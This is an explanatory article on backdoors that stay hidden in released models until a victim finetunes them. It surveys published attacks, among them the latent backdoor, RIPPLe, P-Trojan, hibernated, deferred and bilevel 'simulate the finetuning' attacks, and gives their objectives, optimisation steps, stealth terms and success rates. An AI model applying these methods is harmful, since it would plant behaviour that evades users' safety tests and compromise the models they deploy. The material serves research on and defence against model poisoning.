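# Backdoors that stay hidden until the victim finetunes the model

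## What is a backdoor that appears only after finetuning?

A finetuning-activated backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a model so that it stays hidden when people test the published version, but appears once someone trains the model further on ordinary data. The attacker doesn't need to tamper with that further training. In *Watch Your Steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) planted such a backdoor in Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model with about a billion parameters. Before finetuning, the model used the word "McDonald" in 0.3% of its answers to about 1,500 general questions. The researchers then trained it for 2,000 steps on PubMedQA, a collection of questions about biomedical research, as an unsuspecting user might, and the rate rose to 48.3%. A model without the backdoor, given the same training, used the word in 0.0% of its answers, so the medical questions alone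 did not cause the increase.

### Weights, finetuning and model hubs

A neural network is a formula with a very large number of adjustable numbers, its weights. The whole list of weights goes by the symbol θ. To train the network, a developer picks a loss function L, which scores how far the outputs lie from the right answers in a set of examples. The gradient of L gives, for every weight at once, the direction in which the error grows fastest. Gradient descent takes a small step the other way, again and again:

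$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. A toy model makes this concrete. Let it have one weight w and predict w·x for an input x, and let the only training example be x = 1 with the right answer 3. The squared error is (w − 3)². At w = 1.9 its slope is −2.2, so a step with learning rate 0.1 moves w to 2.12, a little nearer to 3.

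Finetuning is this same procedure, except that it starts from weights someone else has trained and uses a smaller dataset chosen for a particular purpose. Most people who want a specialised model finetune one, because training a large model from scratch costs far more than they can spend. They get the starting weights from public hubs. Hugging Face, the best-known hub, already hosts millions of finetuned models, according to Gloaguen and colleagues. A user who downloads a model, checks it and then trains it on data they chose will naturally assume that any change in the model comes from those data, and the attack exploits that assumption.

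### Backdoors, input triggers and success rates

Backdoors existed before anyone designed them to appear only after finetuning. *Dormant Neural Trojans* (Fu, Kiourti and Li, 2022) repeats the standard example of an image classifier that handles road signs correctly but outputs "speed limit" when a stop sign has a yellow sticker on it. The sticker is the input trigger, which is a pattern, word or image patch that activates the planted behaviour. The classic way to plant a backdoor, known as BadNets, is to add images with the trigger and a false label to the training data.

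Researchers score such attacks by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test inputs on which the planted behaviour appears. To interpret the ASR of a finetuning-activated attack, readers need to know whether it was measured before or after finetuning.

A smaller problem with image classifiers is that even a clean one assigns some triggered pictures to the attacker's target class, because they belong there. Fu and colleagues measured a rate of 10.9% for an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, which is about the share that would belong to the target class by chance. The distortion is much worse with two classes. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) therefore also reports a stricter rate, which leaves out pictures that truly belong to the target class and counts a success only when the trigger changes a prediction from another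 class to the target. On tissue slides labelled "tumour" or "no tumour", one older attack scored 57.0% on the usual measure and 1.9% on the strict one.

### What the attacker can and cannot do

The attacker starts with a working model and can change its weights in any way. They then publish the model and do no further work on it. The victim downloads it, perhaps runs safety tests, and trains it on clean data with unmodified code. The attacker cannot add to that data or control the learning rate, the number of steps, or any other part of the victim's set-up. They also need the released model to perform well, since few people download a bad one.

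Published attacks differ in what they assume the attacker knows or can guess about the victim. Gloaguen and colleagues assume no knowledge of the victim's dataset or procedure. Jin and colleagues assume that the attacker can anticipate the kind of task and the class to target, and can collect a small dataset to match. For example, an attacker who expects the victim to train a pneumonia detector might gather some public chest X-rays. These images need not appear in the victim's data, but the attacker must guess the kind of task correctly, and Jin and colleagues do not claim that the attack carries over to unrelated tasks. Success rates from the two settings are therefore not directly comparable.

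The victim may well test the model before finetuning it, and afterwards they measure how well it does the job they finetuned it for. But they don't run general tests again on the finetuned model. Gloaguen and colleagues say this is why a model with an advertising backdoor could reach deployment unnoticed.

In symbols, let ft stand for the victim's finetuning, so that ft(θ) is the list of weights that comes out when θ goes in. The attacker wants a θ for which

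$$\mathrm{ASR}(\theta) \le \varepsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{ASR}(\mathrm{ft}(\theta)) \ge \tau$$

with ε close to zero and τ as high as possible. Shin and Park (2024), in *Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors*, set up the problem for image classifiers in nearly this form. They minimise the backdoor's failures in the finetuned model, under the constraint that the backdoor fails almost always in the released one, and they add that both models must stay accurate on clean pictures. The difficulty sits in ft. It depends on data the attacker never sees and on accidents such as the order of the examples, and Jin and colleagues accordingly treat the finetuned weights as a random draw.

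The toy model can satisfy both conditions if it has a second weight b and prints an advertisement whenever w + b exceeds 2. The attacker publishes w = 1.9 and b = 0, so the sum is 1.9 and no advertisement appears. The victim's single example involves only w·x, so one step of finetuning moves w to 2.12 and leaves b unchanged. The sum now exceeds 2, and the advertisement appears. In a clean model with b = −10, the same step on the same data does not produce an advertisement. With a billion weights, the attacker has no such obvious threshold to set by hand and has to search for a θ with these properties by optimisation.

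### Four attacks that look similar

| Attack | What the attacker does, and when | What brings the behaviour out | What a tester of the released model would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backdoor | Plants it before release | The input trigger | Normal outputs, unless a test input contains the trigger |
| Persistent backdoor | Plants it before release and hardens it against finetuning | The input trigger, before and after finetuning | The same as for an ordinary backdoor |
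| Poisoned finetuning data | Slips bad examples into the victim's dataset | The victim's training on those examples, sometimes with an input trigger | Nothing unusual: the released model is clean |
| Dormant Trojan | Plants it before release, then alters the weights of the deployed copy | The secret weight change together with the input trigger | Nothing unusual, even with the trigger |
| Finetuning-activated attack | Plants it before release, then leaves the model alone | The victim's own clean finetuning, sometimes with an input trigger | Nothing unusual, even with the trigger |

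Finetuning can weaken or remove an ordinary backdoor. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) tests this by finetuning a backdoored classifier of German traffic signs on a much smaller set of Belgian ones. The BadNets backdoor faded slowly, while another that the attacker had written into the weights by hand disappeared after a single pass through the data. Persistent backdoors are designed to survive finetuning. But because they already work at release, they often leave the published weights visibly compromised, as Jin and colleagues note. Many detection methods search for an input that makes a model misbehave, and such an input already exists for these models.

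In a data-poisoning attack, the published model is clean and the attacker tampers with the victim's finetuning dataset. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a survey by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), calls this the most common assumption in the literature on attacks around finetuning. The victim might catch the poisoning by inspecting the data. Inspecting the data doesn't help against a finetuning-activated attack, because the data are clean.

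Dormant Trojans come closest ("Trojan" is another word for a backdoor). Fu and colleagues train a network around a secret weight key δ, which is a fixed change to the weights of one layer. With its original weights θ, the network correctly labels pictures that contain the trigger. With weights θ + δ, it assigns them all to the target class but handles clean pictures as before. The training objective is the sum of the errors at both settings. On CIFAR-10, a key that changed only five weights raised the share of triggered pictures assigned to the target class from 8.7% to 98.4%. Two detection methods that try to reconstruct the trigger identified the correct target class for ordinary backdoored networks on all four image datasets, but never for the dormant ones. Fu and colleagues report only a single run.

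Fu and colleagues' attack requires someone to add δ to the victim's copy after deployment. They concede that this takes a stronger attacker than ordinary backdoors do, one who can write to the weights of a running system. A backdoor activated by finetuning has almost the same mathematical form. Finetuning also adds some change Δ to the weights, so ft(θ) = θ + Δ, and Δ plays the role of δ. But Fu and colleagues could choose δ first and train the network to fit it, whereas Δ comes from the victim and differs from one victim to the next. The attacker therefore has to build a backdoor that activates for a whole family of changes without having seen any of them.

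Other routine changes to a model can also activate a hidden backdoor. In quantization-activated attacks, the behaviour appears when a user rounds the weights to fewer bits to save memory.

### With and without an input trigger

The advertising attack needs no trigger. Once the user has finetuned the model, its answer to any prompt may include the brand name. Gloaguen and colleagues use this to distinguish their attack from ordinary backdoors, which require someone to supply a particular input. But the two are easy to combine. In a second experiment, they planted the advertisement so that it would appear only in answers to prompts containing the word "sudo". Before finetuning, the keyword had no effect, with the brand name appearing in 0.1% of answers. After finetuning on PubMedQA, the brand name appeared in 49.2% of answers to prompts with the keyword and 0.4% of answers to prompts without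 it.

The image attacks by Shin and Park and by Jin and colleagues need both finetuning and a trigger. Finetuning makes the backdoor work, and a patch or pattern in the image then sets it off. The attacker still does nothing to the model after release, but someone has to give it an image that contains the trigger.

Which version is worse depends on the attacker's goal. A backdoor without a trigger affects every user, so a victim who reads a few dozen answers from the finetuned model has a good chance of noticing it. Adding a trigger hides the behaviour from that check too. Li and colleagues make a related distinction across the field, between backdoors that depend on a condition in the input and what they call safety alignment drift, a broad change in which requests a model refuses that needs no trigger. Drift matters here because it also happens without an attacker.

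### Why a clean model must go through the same finetuning

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and ordinary finetuning weakens that training. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, first documented this on Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They finetuned the models on common datasets of harmless instructions and helpful answers, such as Alpaca and Dolly, then tested them on 330 harmful requests from 11 categories, using GPT-4 to grade the replies. The models became less safe, though less so than after finetuning on deliberately harmful examples. The researchers suggested that a model may forget its safety training as it learns new material, or that helpfulness and harmlessness may conflict.

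Newer models have the same weakness. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, finetuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples, and the share of harmful requests that drew an unsafe answer rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. With LoRA, which saves compute by freezing the original weights and training small added matrices, the share was 2.4% after 100 examples but 44.8% after 5,000. The full-finetuning recipe seems harsh, since the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, also fell from 68.6 to 55.0, and a gentler recipe might do less harm. Still, the damage to refusals was disproportionately large. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety in two models after LoRA finetuning on school maths problems, though the loss was again smaller than with harmful data.

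Guo and colleagues also looked for the cause, and found that the popular explanation, a few examples whose gradients conflict with the safety training, accounts for only part of the damage. When they picked the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict by one measure, the unsafe share still reached 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for 100 random examples. They then copied the final layer's activations (the intermediate numbers computed there) from the safe model into the finetuned one at the first word of the answer. This closed 96.9% of the gap between the two models in how strongly they favour refusing over complying. Ten safety examples were enough to bring the unsafe share down to zero. These results suggest that the finetuned model still represents the difference between harmful and harmless requests, but no longer reliably turns it into a refusal. Shin and Park took their idea from this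 kind of fragility. If later training can partly undo safety training, it might also undo an attacker's effort to suppress a backdoor.

All this makes a before-and-after comparison of the attacked model insufficient. For the advertisement it hardly matters, because harmless finetuning does not make a clean model mention McDonald's. It matters a great deal when the planted behaviour is a loss of refusals. Gloaguen and colleagues finetuned an unattacked Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on programming exercises, and its rate of answering harmful requests went from 4.4% to 42.7% with no attacker anywhere. The quantity to look at is therefore

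$$\mathrm{ASR}(\mathrm{ft}(\theta)) - \mathrm{ASR}(\mathrm{ft}(\theta_{\text{clean}}))$$

where θ_clean is a comparable model without the planted behaviour and ft is the same finetuning in both terms. Gloaguen and colleagues use a ratio instead, and mark an attack as successful when its rate is at least twice that of the finetuned clean model. That is a demanding bar when the clean model already stands at 42.7%, and hardly a bar at all when it stands at zero.

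## How did the earliest attacks use finetuning to complete a backdoor?

An attacker who wants the victim's finetuning to complete a backdoor has to know something about that finetuning in advance. The earliest attacks each relied on one of three regularities rather than simulating the finetuning. Victims often leave most of a network's layers unchanged, a training step follows a gradient that the attacker can estimate from similar data, and networks easily relearn a behaviour after training has suppressed it.

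### A backdoor for a class that does not exist yet

Each layer of an image classifier turns the numbers from the previous layer into new numbers, and the last layer produces a score for every class. The numbers in between are the network's internal representation of the picture. To make a classifier recognise new classes, people usually replace the last layer and freeze most of the others, leaving their weights unchanged. Researchers call this transfer learning.

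Yao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Regula Sub-rosa*, built an attack on this habit, the latent backdoor. Suppose that a company plans to download a model that recognises celebrities and finetune it to recognise its employees. The attacker wants to pass as one of those employees and has some photos of them. The attack then takes five steps:

1. The attacker gives the model a temporary last layer that includes the employee as a class, and retrains it on photos of the employee and of other people.
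2. They pick a layer K and compute a trigger, a small square of pixels in the corner of the picture, that makes anyone's photo look like the employee's at layer K.
3. They adjust the model's weights to make the match closer.
4. They throw away the temporary last layer and put the celebrity layer back.
5. They publish the model with the advice to freeze at least the first K layers.

In the third step, the attacker minimises

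$$\ell(y, F(x)) + \lambda\, D\big(F_K(x_{\text{trig}}),\, \phi\big)$$

where ℓ is the ordinary classification error, F_K(x_trig) is the representation at layer K of a picture with the trigger, φ is the typical representation of the employee's photos, D is the mean squared difference between the two, and λ sets how much the match counts.

The released model has no output for the employee, so no test can make it produce the employee's name. The victim adds that output, and during finetuning the new last layer learns from genuine photos to map φ to the employee's name. A stranger's photo with the trigger also produces something very close to φ at layer K, so the later layers receive nearly the same numbers as they would for the employee and output the same name.

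After finetuning, the attack success rate was 96.6% on handwritten digits and 100% on traffic signs, faces and irises, although the attacker had at most 50 pictures of the target. With a single picture, it ranged from 46.6% on digits to 92.4% on faces. Computing the trigger matters a lot, since the success rate with random squares stayed below 20% on traffic signs. Yao and colleagues call the finetuned models' accuracies comparable to those of models that started from a clean model. That is fair for the other three tasks but generous for faces, where accuracy was 91.8%, against 97.4% with a clean starting model.

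An attacker can also target classes that nobody needs yet. Yao and colleagues imagined an attacker who plants backdoors for several politicians, hoping that one becomes president and that the White House then adds the new president to a face recognition system. The attack success rate stayed close to 100% with up to three targets in one model and fell to 60% with nine.

The attack depends on the frozen layers. In the face model, which has 16 layers, Yao and colleagues planted the backdoor at layer 14. When the victim's training changed any earlier layer, the ASR dropped from 100% to 0%, because the altered weights no longer mapped the trigger to φ. A victim who routinely trains every layer therefore defeats the attack, even without knowing about it. The attacker can't move the backdoor much earlier, because early layers output far more numbers (about 25,000 in the face model) and the optimisation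 often failed to match them all. Yao and colleagues recommend training more layers as a defence, the only one of the four they tried that worked with tolerable drawbacks, but they warn that a victim with little data may lose accuracy this way.

A tester might also notice unusual predictions before any finetuning. When Shin and Park fed pictures with the trigger to a released model with a latent backdoor, the model gave some classes unusually high confidence, and for several classes the confidence hardly varied from picture to picture. With clean pictures, it spread its confidence fairly evenly across the classes. So the trigger already affects the released model's predictions, even though the model lacks the target class.

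### What one finetuning step does to a backdoor

If the victim trains all the weights, the attacker can't put the backdoor in weights that finetuning will leave unchanged, so they need to know whether finetuning will strengthen or weaken it. They can work this out for a single training step with a short calculation.

Let L_A be the attack loss, which is low when the planted behaviour appears, and L_F the loss that the victim minimises. For a small change d in the weights, Taylor's expansion gives

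$$L_A(\theta + d) = L_A(\theta) + \nabla L_A(\theta)\cdot d + O(\lVert d\rVert^2)$$

The dot stands for the inner product: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. One step of gradient descent on the victim's data makes the change d = −η∇L_F(θ). Substituting this and dropping the last term, which is tiny when η is small, leaves

$$L_A\big(\theta - \eta\nabla L_F(\theta)\big) - L_A(\theta) \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_A(\theta)\cdot\nabla L_F(\theta)$$

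When the inner product of the two gradients is positive, a step that lowers the victim's loss also lowers the attack loss, so the victim strengthens the backdoor without knowing it. When the inner product is negative, the same step weakens the backdoor.

The toy model from the previous section prints an advertisement when w + b exceeds 2. Its attack loss can be the amount by which w + b falls short of that threshold, L_A = 2 − (w + b), which has slope −1 in both weights. At w = 1.9, the victim's gradient is −2.2 for w and 0 for b, so its inner product with the attack loss's gradient is 2.2. One step with learning rate 0.1 lowers the attack loss by 0.22, from 0.1 to −0.12, and the model prints the advertisement. If the right answer in the victim's example were 1 instead of 3, the victim's gradient for w would be 1.8, and the same step would raise the attack loss by 0.18.

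The clean model with b = −10 has the same inner product, 2.2, but its attack loss only falls from 10.1 to 9.88. Alignment determines which way finetuning moves the model, but the attacker must also choose where the released model starts. A model with a persistent backdoor starts on the harmful side of the threshold and must stay there. If finetuning is meant to activate the backdoor, the model must start on the harmless side, close enough for the victim's training to move it across.

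The calculation also covers only one step, and victims take hundreds or thousands. Over T steps, the changes add up to roughly

$$-\eta\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\nabla L_A(\theta_t)\cdot\nabla L_F(\theta_t)$$

The attacker can shape the first term because θ₀ is the released model. Every later term depends on weights that the victim's data have already changed, which is why later attacks simulate many steps. Methods based only on the first term rely on the alignment lasting.

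### Alignment to keep a backdoor alive

Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, derived this one-step expression and built an attack on it, RIPPLe. They wanted a backdoor in a language model that would still work after the victim had finetuned every weight. Their attacker minimises

$$L_A(\theta) + \lambda \max\big(0,\; -\nabla L_A(\theta)\cdot\nabla L_F(\theta)\big)$$

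The first term of RIPPLe's loss makes the backdoor work in the released weights. The second term penalizes a negative inner product between the gradients of the backdoor loss and the victim's finetuning loss, L_F. This discourages finetuning from weakening the backdoor but doesn't reward finetuning that strengthens it, so RIPPLe produces a persistent backdoor rather than one that finetuning completes. The attacker doesn't know the true L_F, so they compute a substitute on proxy data, such as reviews from another website.

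Minimising the penalty exactly would require derivatives of gradients, which take a lot of computation. Kurita and colleagues ignored these second-order effects by treating the finetuning gradient as a constant, and this did no harm in preliminary experiments. They note that the method resembles a first-order version of meta-learning, a family of techniques for finding good starting weights for further training.

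The main test used BERT, an early language model, which the victim finetuned to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The triggers were rare letter pairs such as "cf", and the attack succeeded when inserting one turned a negative sentence positive. In a clean model, this happened 4.2% of the time. Kurita and colleagues compared RIPPLe with ordinary poisoning in the style of BadNets:

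| Attacker's data | ASR after finetuning, ordinary poisoning | ASR after finetuning, RIPPLe | Clean accuracy, ordinary poisoning | Clean accuracy, RIPPLe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The victim's own dataset | 100% | 100% | 91.5% | 93.1% |
| IMDb reviews | 14.5% | 99.8% | 83.1% | 92.7% |
| Yelp reviews | 100% | 100% | 90.8% | 92.4% |
| Amazon reviews | 100% | 100% | 91.4% | 92.2% |

Only the IMDb result looks like strong evidence for alignment. In the other three cases, ordinary poisoning survived finetuning well, and the penalty added only one or two points of accuracy. The experiment therefore supports the claim that alignment reduces the conflict between the two kinds of training, but it gives less evidence about how often a backdoor needs that help to survive.

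Kurita and colleagues also edited the trigger word's embedding, the list of numbers a language model stores for each word. They replaced it with the average embedding of ten words that strongly indicate a positive review, taken from a model they had finetuned themselves. This step doesn't use gradients of the whole model. Since the trigger hardly ever occurs in the victim's data, finetuning barely changes its embedding. The latent backdoor also relies on a part of the model that finetuning leaves intact, but here no one has to freeze that part.

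In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) applied gradient alignment to newer models that generate text. Their attack, P-Trojan, optimizes the trigger and leaves the training objective unchanged. The attacker tries replacing the trigger's tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes) and keeps the replacements that make the gradients of the attack loss and the clean loss most similar. To reduce computation, the attacker compares gradients with respect to only the final layer's output instead of billions of weights. The attacker then plants the backdoor by ordinary training on a mixture of clean and poisoned examples.

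The backdoor made three models with between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters refuse to answer whenever the trigger appeared. It worked 100% of the time at release, and still did after the victim finetuned the model on clean film reviews, the same task the attacker had poisoned. Triggers optimised for the attack loss alone also worked 100% of the time at release, but after the same finetuning they worked 91%, 4% and 77% of the time on the three models. A well-optimised trigger is evidently not enough to survive finetuning reliably, and alignment accounts for much of the difference.

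Cui and colleagues report attack success rates of 99% to 100% after further finetuning on maths and programming. For the two larger models, however, they had mixed 2,000 clean film reviews into that training, a common way to prevent a model from forgetting an earlier task. Without the reviews, the attack success rate on Qwen2.5-1.5B fell to 67% and accuracy on film reviews fell to 80.8%, so the backdoor survives best when the victim's finetuning also preserves the task it is attached to.

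Their theory has the same limit. They bound the attack loss after finetuning by

$$L_A(\theta+\delta) \le L_A(\theta) + \tfrac{\beta}{2}r^2 - vGr\cos\alpha$$

where r is the largest possible size of the change δ, cos α is the similarity of the two gradients, and β, v and G are constants. This is the one-step expansion with its remainder included, and the proof assumes that δ follows the clean gradient of the poisoned task. Cui and colleagues conclude that with perfect alignment, finetuning cannot make the backdoor worse. But even with cos α = 1, that follows only for r up to 2vG/β. Beyond that point the squared term dominates and the bound guarantees nothing.

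### Alignment to make a backdoor appear

In *Hibernated Backdoor*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2022) used related gradients but began from the opposite starting point, with an image classifier that ignores the trigger until someone finetunes it. They assume that a vendor acquires the model, tests it thoroughly and installs it on customers' devices, where it continues to train on each customer's private data. The vendor never has the finetuned models, so it can't run backdoor detectors on them, and the customers have no means to run the detectors themselves.

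Ning and colleagues maximise mutual information instead of the inner product. Mutual information measures how much one random quantity reveals about another, in this case the gradient from a clean picture with its correct label and the gradient from the same picture with the trigger and the attacker's label. It is very hard to compute for such long lists of numbers, so the attacker estimates it by training a small second network to distinguish matching pairs of gradients from mismatched ones, where the clean gradient comes from a different picture. The better the network distinguishes them, the higher the estimate.

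The attacker repeatedly trains the classifier on ordinary pictures, then changes both networks to raise the estimate, and then trains the classifier on pictures that contain the trigger but have their correct labels. This third update switches the backdoor off, and once the rounds have converged, the attacker repeats only this update until the trigger has no effect. In the toy model, raising the estimate is meant to make finetuning push the model towards the threshold, while training with correct labels keeps the released model below it.

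This reasoning has a gap, because mutual information doesn't distinguish between gradients that align and gradients that oppose each other. If the malicious gradient were always the exact opposite of the clean one, each would fully determine the other, yet finetuning would weaken the backdoor. Ning and colleagues present the link between mutual information and activation as speculation, so the case for it is experimental.

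In experiments on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the trigger was a small white block and the target class was "0". Finetuning on only 100 clean images raised the attack success rate (ASR) from 0.16%, about the same as for a clean model, to 98.22%. On ten-class subsets of two larger photo collections, and on CIFAR-10, the ASR after finetuning was between 90.2% and 99.0%. The ASR rose slightly as the victim trained more layers, whereas a latent backdoor faded under the same conditions.

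A cautious vendor could finetune the model on some test data and then look for a backdoor. Ning and colleagues anticipated this with a version that responds only to particular finetuning data. They used digits with white padding at the edges as a stand-in for one customer's pictures, and varied the share of padded digits in the finetuning set:

| Share of padded digits in the finetuning data | ASR after finetuning |
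|---|---|
| 0% | 0.44% |
| 40% | 4.97% |
| 60% | 16.26% |
| 80% | 57.34% |
| 100% | 99.84% |

A vendor who finetunes on ordinary digits would not find the backdoor. But the attacker has to know what distinguishes the intended victim's data, and the attack loses most of its effect if the victim mixes in much other data.

### Planting, hiding and relearning

Shin and Park's deferred backdoor does not use gradients between the two tasks. It relies on the backdoor's suppression being as fragile as safety training. The attacker first plants an ordinary backdoor by poisoning 10% of the training pictures. The attacker then hides it, as Ning and colleagues do, by training on pictures that have the trigger and their correct labels, but updates only some of the layers, so part of the network still carries the backdoor. The victim's finetuning is supposed to disrupt the suppression and reactivate the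 backdoor.

The attacker updates different layers depending on whether the network uses batch normalisation, a common component that rescales the numbers inside a network according to their average and spread in recent batches of data.

- Without batch normalisation, the attacker updates the last few layers. The early layers still respond to the trigger, and the last ones learn to cancel that response. Victims often finetune precisely these last layers, which disturbs the cancellation.
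- With batch normalisation, the attacker updates the first few layers and keeps the stored averages fixed. The early layers then suppress the response to the trigger without removing it entirely. When the victim finetunes, the averages adapt to the new data, and the rescaling amplifies what is left of the response.

Shin and Park offer these as explanations of what they observed and leave the mathematics to future work. They tested the attack on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. They used three networks and two kinds of trigger, a visible patch and an invisible pattern that differs from picture to picture. The victim finetuned on pictures that the attacker had held back from the same dataset.

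| Network | Trigger | CIFAR-10: ASR before finetuning | CIFAR-10: ASR after | Tiny ImageNet: ASR before | Tiny ImageNet: ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Patch | 0.07% | 94.07% | 0.46% | 32.70% |
| ResNet18 | Invisible | 0.27% | 84.65% | 0.04% | 82.16% |
| VGG16 | Patch | 0.04% | 93.23% | 0.18% | 27.00% |
| VGG16 | Invisible | 0.60% | 48.54% | 0.12% | 71.51% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Patch | 0.49% | 86.13% | 0.34% | 0.04% |
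| EfficientNet-B0 | Invisible | 0.38% | 58.17% | 0.26% | 16.52% |

The attack hides the backdoor every time, but finetuning brings it back much less reliably. The patch is the better trigger on CIFAR-10 but the worse one on Tiny ImageNet. There, the patch backdoor in EfficientNet-B0 returns only if the victim trains every layer, which raises the ASR to nearly 30%. Finetuning on artificially degraded pictures had inconsistent effects. For the patch on Tiny ImageNet, it raised ResNet18's ASR from 32.70% to over 90% in many of the tests but lowered VGG16's to zero in all of them.

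This erratic pattern is to be expected from the method. The attacker suppresses the backdoor in a deliberately fragile way and relies on the victim's finetuning to undo the suppression. But the attacker's training doesn't take finetuning into account, so it doesn't push the released model towards a state from which finetuning will restore the backdoor.

### What the attacks require of the victim

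| Attack | Does the trigger work at release? | What the attacker needs | What the victim has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent backdoor | No, the target class is missing | A few pictures of the target | Add the target as a class and freeze the layers up to the backdoor |
| RIPPLe | Yes | Data for the same kind of task | Finetune for that task, on text where the trigger is rare |
| P-Trojan | Yes | Data for the poisoned task | Keep the model good at that task |
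| Hibernated backdoor | No | Data that resemble the victim's | Finetune on similar data |
| Deferred backdoor | No | Data for the model's original task | Continue training on that task |

These attacks place strict requirements on the victim's data. In Ning and colleagues' MNIST experiment, attacker and victim both used MNIST digits, and Shin and Park's victim kept the same classes and at most used degraded pictures. Neither experiment tested finetuning for a different task. The latent backdoor allows a change of task, for example from recognising faces to recognising irises, but the attacker has to foresee the new task and collect pictures for it.

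Ning and colleagues presented their 2022 attack as the first hibernated backdoor, and discussed the latent backdoor as its closest predecessor. In 2024, Shin and Park claimed to be the first to hide a backdoor's function temporarily and then reactivate it. Their comparison with earlier work includes the latent backdoor and attacks activated by a request to delete training data, but it omits Ning and colleagues' attack, which also fits that description. Because of these earlier attacks, Gloaguen and colleagues' later claim to the first finetuning-activated attack could hold only for language models. RIPPLe and P-Trojan don't contradict that narrower claim, because in both of them the trigger already works before the victim does anything.

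## How can the victim's finetuning be simulated inside the attack?

An attacker with some data of their own can finetune a copy of the model, check whether the planted behaviour appears, and adjust the weights they plan to release. Repeating this a few thousand times makes simulating the victim's finetuning part of the attacker's training. The approach requires no frozen layers and accounts for later finetuning steps, which an attacker would miss by comparing gradients only at the released weights. The hard part is that the attacker measures success at the finetuned weights but can only change the released ones.

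### A problem with two levels

The attacker looks for the weights θ that solve

$$\min_\theta\; L_A\big(\mathrm{ft}(\theta)\big) + \lambda\, S(\theta)$$

The attacker computes the attack loss L_A at the finetuned weights ft(θ) and the stealth term S at the released weights θ. S is low when the released model behaves like a clean one, and λ sets how much stealth counts.

Gloaguen and colleagues use a stealth term that compares the released model's output probabilities with those of a clean model. The term uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. *Dormant Backdoor*, by Li, Wang and colleagues, does the same for image classifiers.

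Since the attacker can't compute the real ft, they replace it with k steps of gradient descent on proxy data:

$$\theta_0 = \theta, \qquad \theta_{i+1} = \theta_i - \alpha\,\nabla L_i(\theta_i), \qquad \mathrm{ft}(\theta) \approx \theta_k$$

Here L_i is the finetuning loss on the i-th batch of proxy data, and α is the learning rate the attacker assumes. Gloaguen and colleagues simulate 50 steps on Alpaca, the general instruction dataset. Dormant Backdoor uses proxy data from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

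The attack then consists of two nested loops:

1. The attacker copies the current weights θ and finetunes the copy for k steps. This is the inner loop.
2. They compute the attack loss on the finetuned copy and the stealth term on θ itself.
3. They work out how a small change in θ would alter the sum of the two, change θ in the direction that lowers it, and throw the copy away.
4. They start again from the new θ. These repetitions form the outer loop.

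This is a bilevel problem, because one minimisation (the victim's) sits inside another (the attacker's). In the textbook version, the inner minimisation runs until it can't improve any further, but victims stop finetuning after a limited number of steps. A large network can also fit a small dataset with many different settings of its weights. For these two reasons, the finetuned weights ft(θ) still depend on the released weights θ, which makes the attack possible. If finetuning always ended at the same best weights wherever it began, ft(θ) would be identical for every θ, and nothing the attacker did before release could affect the result.

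### A toy model with two weights

As an illustration, suppose a model has two weights, a and b, and a harmful score equal to their product, a·b. The victim's finetuning changes only b, by minimising ½(b − 1)². With a learning rate of 0.1, each step closes a tenth of the remaining gap between b and 1. Starting from 0, b reaches 0.10 after one step, 0.41 after 5, 0.93 after 25 and 0.995 after 50.

Suppose the attacker releases a model with a = 1 and b = 0. Its harmful score is 0 at release and 0.995 after 50 steps of finetuning. In a clean model with a = 0, the same finetuning leaves the score at 0. Both models score 0 at release, so nobody can tell them apart by their harmful scores before finetuning.

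The attacker has to find a = 1 by following gradients, starting from the clean model. Let the attack loss be ½(1 − ab)², which reaches zero when the harmful score is 1. Its slope with respect to a is −(1 − ab)b, which equals −b at a = 0. So the attack loss pushes a upwards with a strength equal to b after the simulated finetuning. This strength is 0.10 with one simulated step and about ten times as large with fifty.

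Without simulation, b is still 0 and the slope is also 0, so an attacker who trains only at the released weights gets no indication that a matters. One or two simulated steps help only a little, because they barely move the finetuned copy away from the released model.

### The gradient through finetuning

In the third step of the attack, the attacker needs the gradient of L_A(ft(θ)) with respect to θ. The chain rule gives

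$$\nabla_\theta\, L_A\big(\mathrm{ft}(\theta)\big) = J^\top\, \nabla L_A(\theta_k)$$

The last factor is the ordinary gradient of the attack loss at the finetuned weights. J is the Jacobian of finetuning, a table with one entry for each pair of a released weight and a finetuned weight. The entry is how much the finetuned weight changes when the released weight changes slightly, relative to the size of that change.

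For plain gradient descent, J has a simple form. A single step turns θ_i into θ_i − α∇L_i(θ_i). If θ_i changes by a small amount d, the first part changes by d and the gradient changes by H_i d, where H_i is the matrix of second derivatives of L_i at θ_i. The Jacobian of the step is therefore I − αH_i, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. For k steps in a row, the Jacobians multiply:

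$$J = (I - \alpha H_{k-1})\cdots(I - \alpha H_1)(I - \alpha H_0)$$

The matrices H_i are symmetric, so transposing J only reverses the order of the factors, and the attacker's gradient is

$$(I - \alpha H_0)(I - \alpha H_1)\cdots(I - \alpha H_{k-1})\,\nabla L_A(\theta_k)$$

Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018), in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, derive the same product for models that learn new tasks quickly.

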